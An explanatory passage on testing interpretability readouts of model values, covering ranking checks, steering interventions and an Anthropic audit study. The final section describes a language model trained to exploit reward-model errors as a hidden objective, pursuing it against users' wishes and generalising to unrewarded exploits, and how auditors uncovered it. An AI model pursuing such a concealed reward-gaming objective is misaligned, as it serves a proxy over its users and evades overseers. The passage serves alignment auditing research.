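In the control example, the wrong model ranks inputs correctly for one target and incorrectly for the other. When the target is 0, the model predicts twice the true distance from the target for every input, so the order is still right. When the target is 10 and the output is 0, it predicts that an input of 5 will hit the target and an input of 10 will miss by 10. In reality, the input of 5 misses by 5 and the input of 10 hits. A check of the ranking therefore has to cover the options and goals that will come up in deployment.

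The PPO critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues measured shows why this test is needed. It predicted returns well overall but was little better than chance at identifying the best next step, so it would probably have been a poor predictor of which step the model would favor.

Changes in rank can be informative even when the ranks themselves are unreliable. Jiang and colleagues trained ten models to avoid a particular word, and the value axis then ranked that word lowest in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%. As with the preferred words, detecting such a small shift requires many trials and a comparison with the earlier model.

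Choices that involve gambles depend on how far apart the values are as well as on their order, so the right order isn't always enough. Amin and Singh's gambles can also test these distances. If the readout puts an option halfway between the best and the worst, the system should be indifferent between that option and a coin flip between the other two. Pairs with a lot at stake need separate checks, because the average share of correctly ranked pairs can hide one disastrous mistake, just as a reward model with a low average error can still lead to high regret.

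### Intervening on the component

An intervention is the strongest of the four tests because it can distinguish a cause from a correlate. It requires a prediction made in advance, because almost any change to a large network will alter its behavior somehow, and someone who looks for an explanation afterward will usually find one.

In Jiang and colleagues' work, the value axis passed a test as a measure of confidence but failed as a measure of which option the model would choose. Steering toward high value had made the model write code with fewer comments, and preference training had raised the value of certain words. If the axis measures confidence, just using a preferred word should have a similar effect to steering. The researchers told 20 of the trained models to use their preferred words when naming functions and variables. The code became shorter and had fewer comments, while other words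 had little effect. In models trained to avoid a word, using that word had the opposite effect. However, raising an option's value didn't make the model pick it more often.

Passing the test is evidence only about the behavior and range of situations tested. Strong interventions can push a network into states it would never reach by itself, where its reactions are little evidence of how it normally works, and weak ones may have effects too small to detect. The size of the effect also matters, because a component can affect behavior in the predicted direction without being the main cause. If raising a readout by its full normal range changes only a few percent of choices, most choices depend mainly on something else.

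### Finding a planted objective

In one experiment, reading a model's internals helped to uncover an objective that training had given it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes how a language model was trained to produce whatever reward models supposedly rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. The model first learned from invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models were said to make, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded it for exploiting some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which is good evidence that it had learned a general objective and not just a set of habits.

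Four teams then searched the model for concerning behavior and its causes, without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it in. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

The successful teams combined several methods, including attempts to provoke revealing answers and searches of the training data. One method for looking inside the network was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks the network's hidden states into features that people can often interpret. Auditors could trace features that were active during suspicious behavior to training documents about the supposed errors of reward models, then confirm what they found by checking the model's answers.

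The experiment doesn't show how well the teams would have done with the internal readings alone, because the teams that had the weights also had the training data. It also had advantages over an ordinary audit, since the model did have a hidden objective, documents in its training data described the errors in plain language, and the researchers could tell the teams whether their answer was right. An objective that arises by accident, like the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, leaves no such documents. Auditors who find nothing in that situation can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or their methods missed it.
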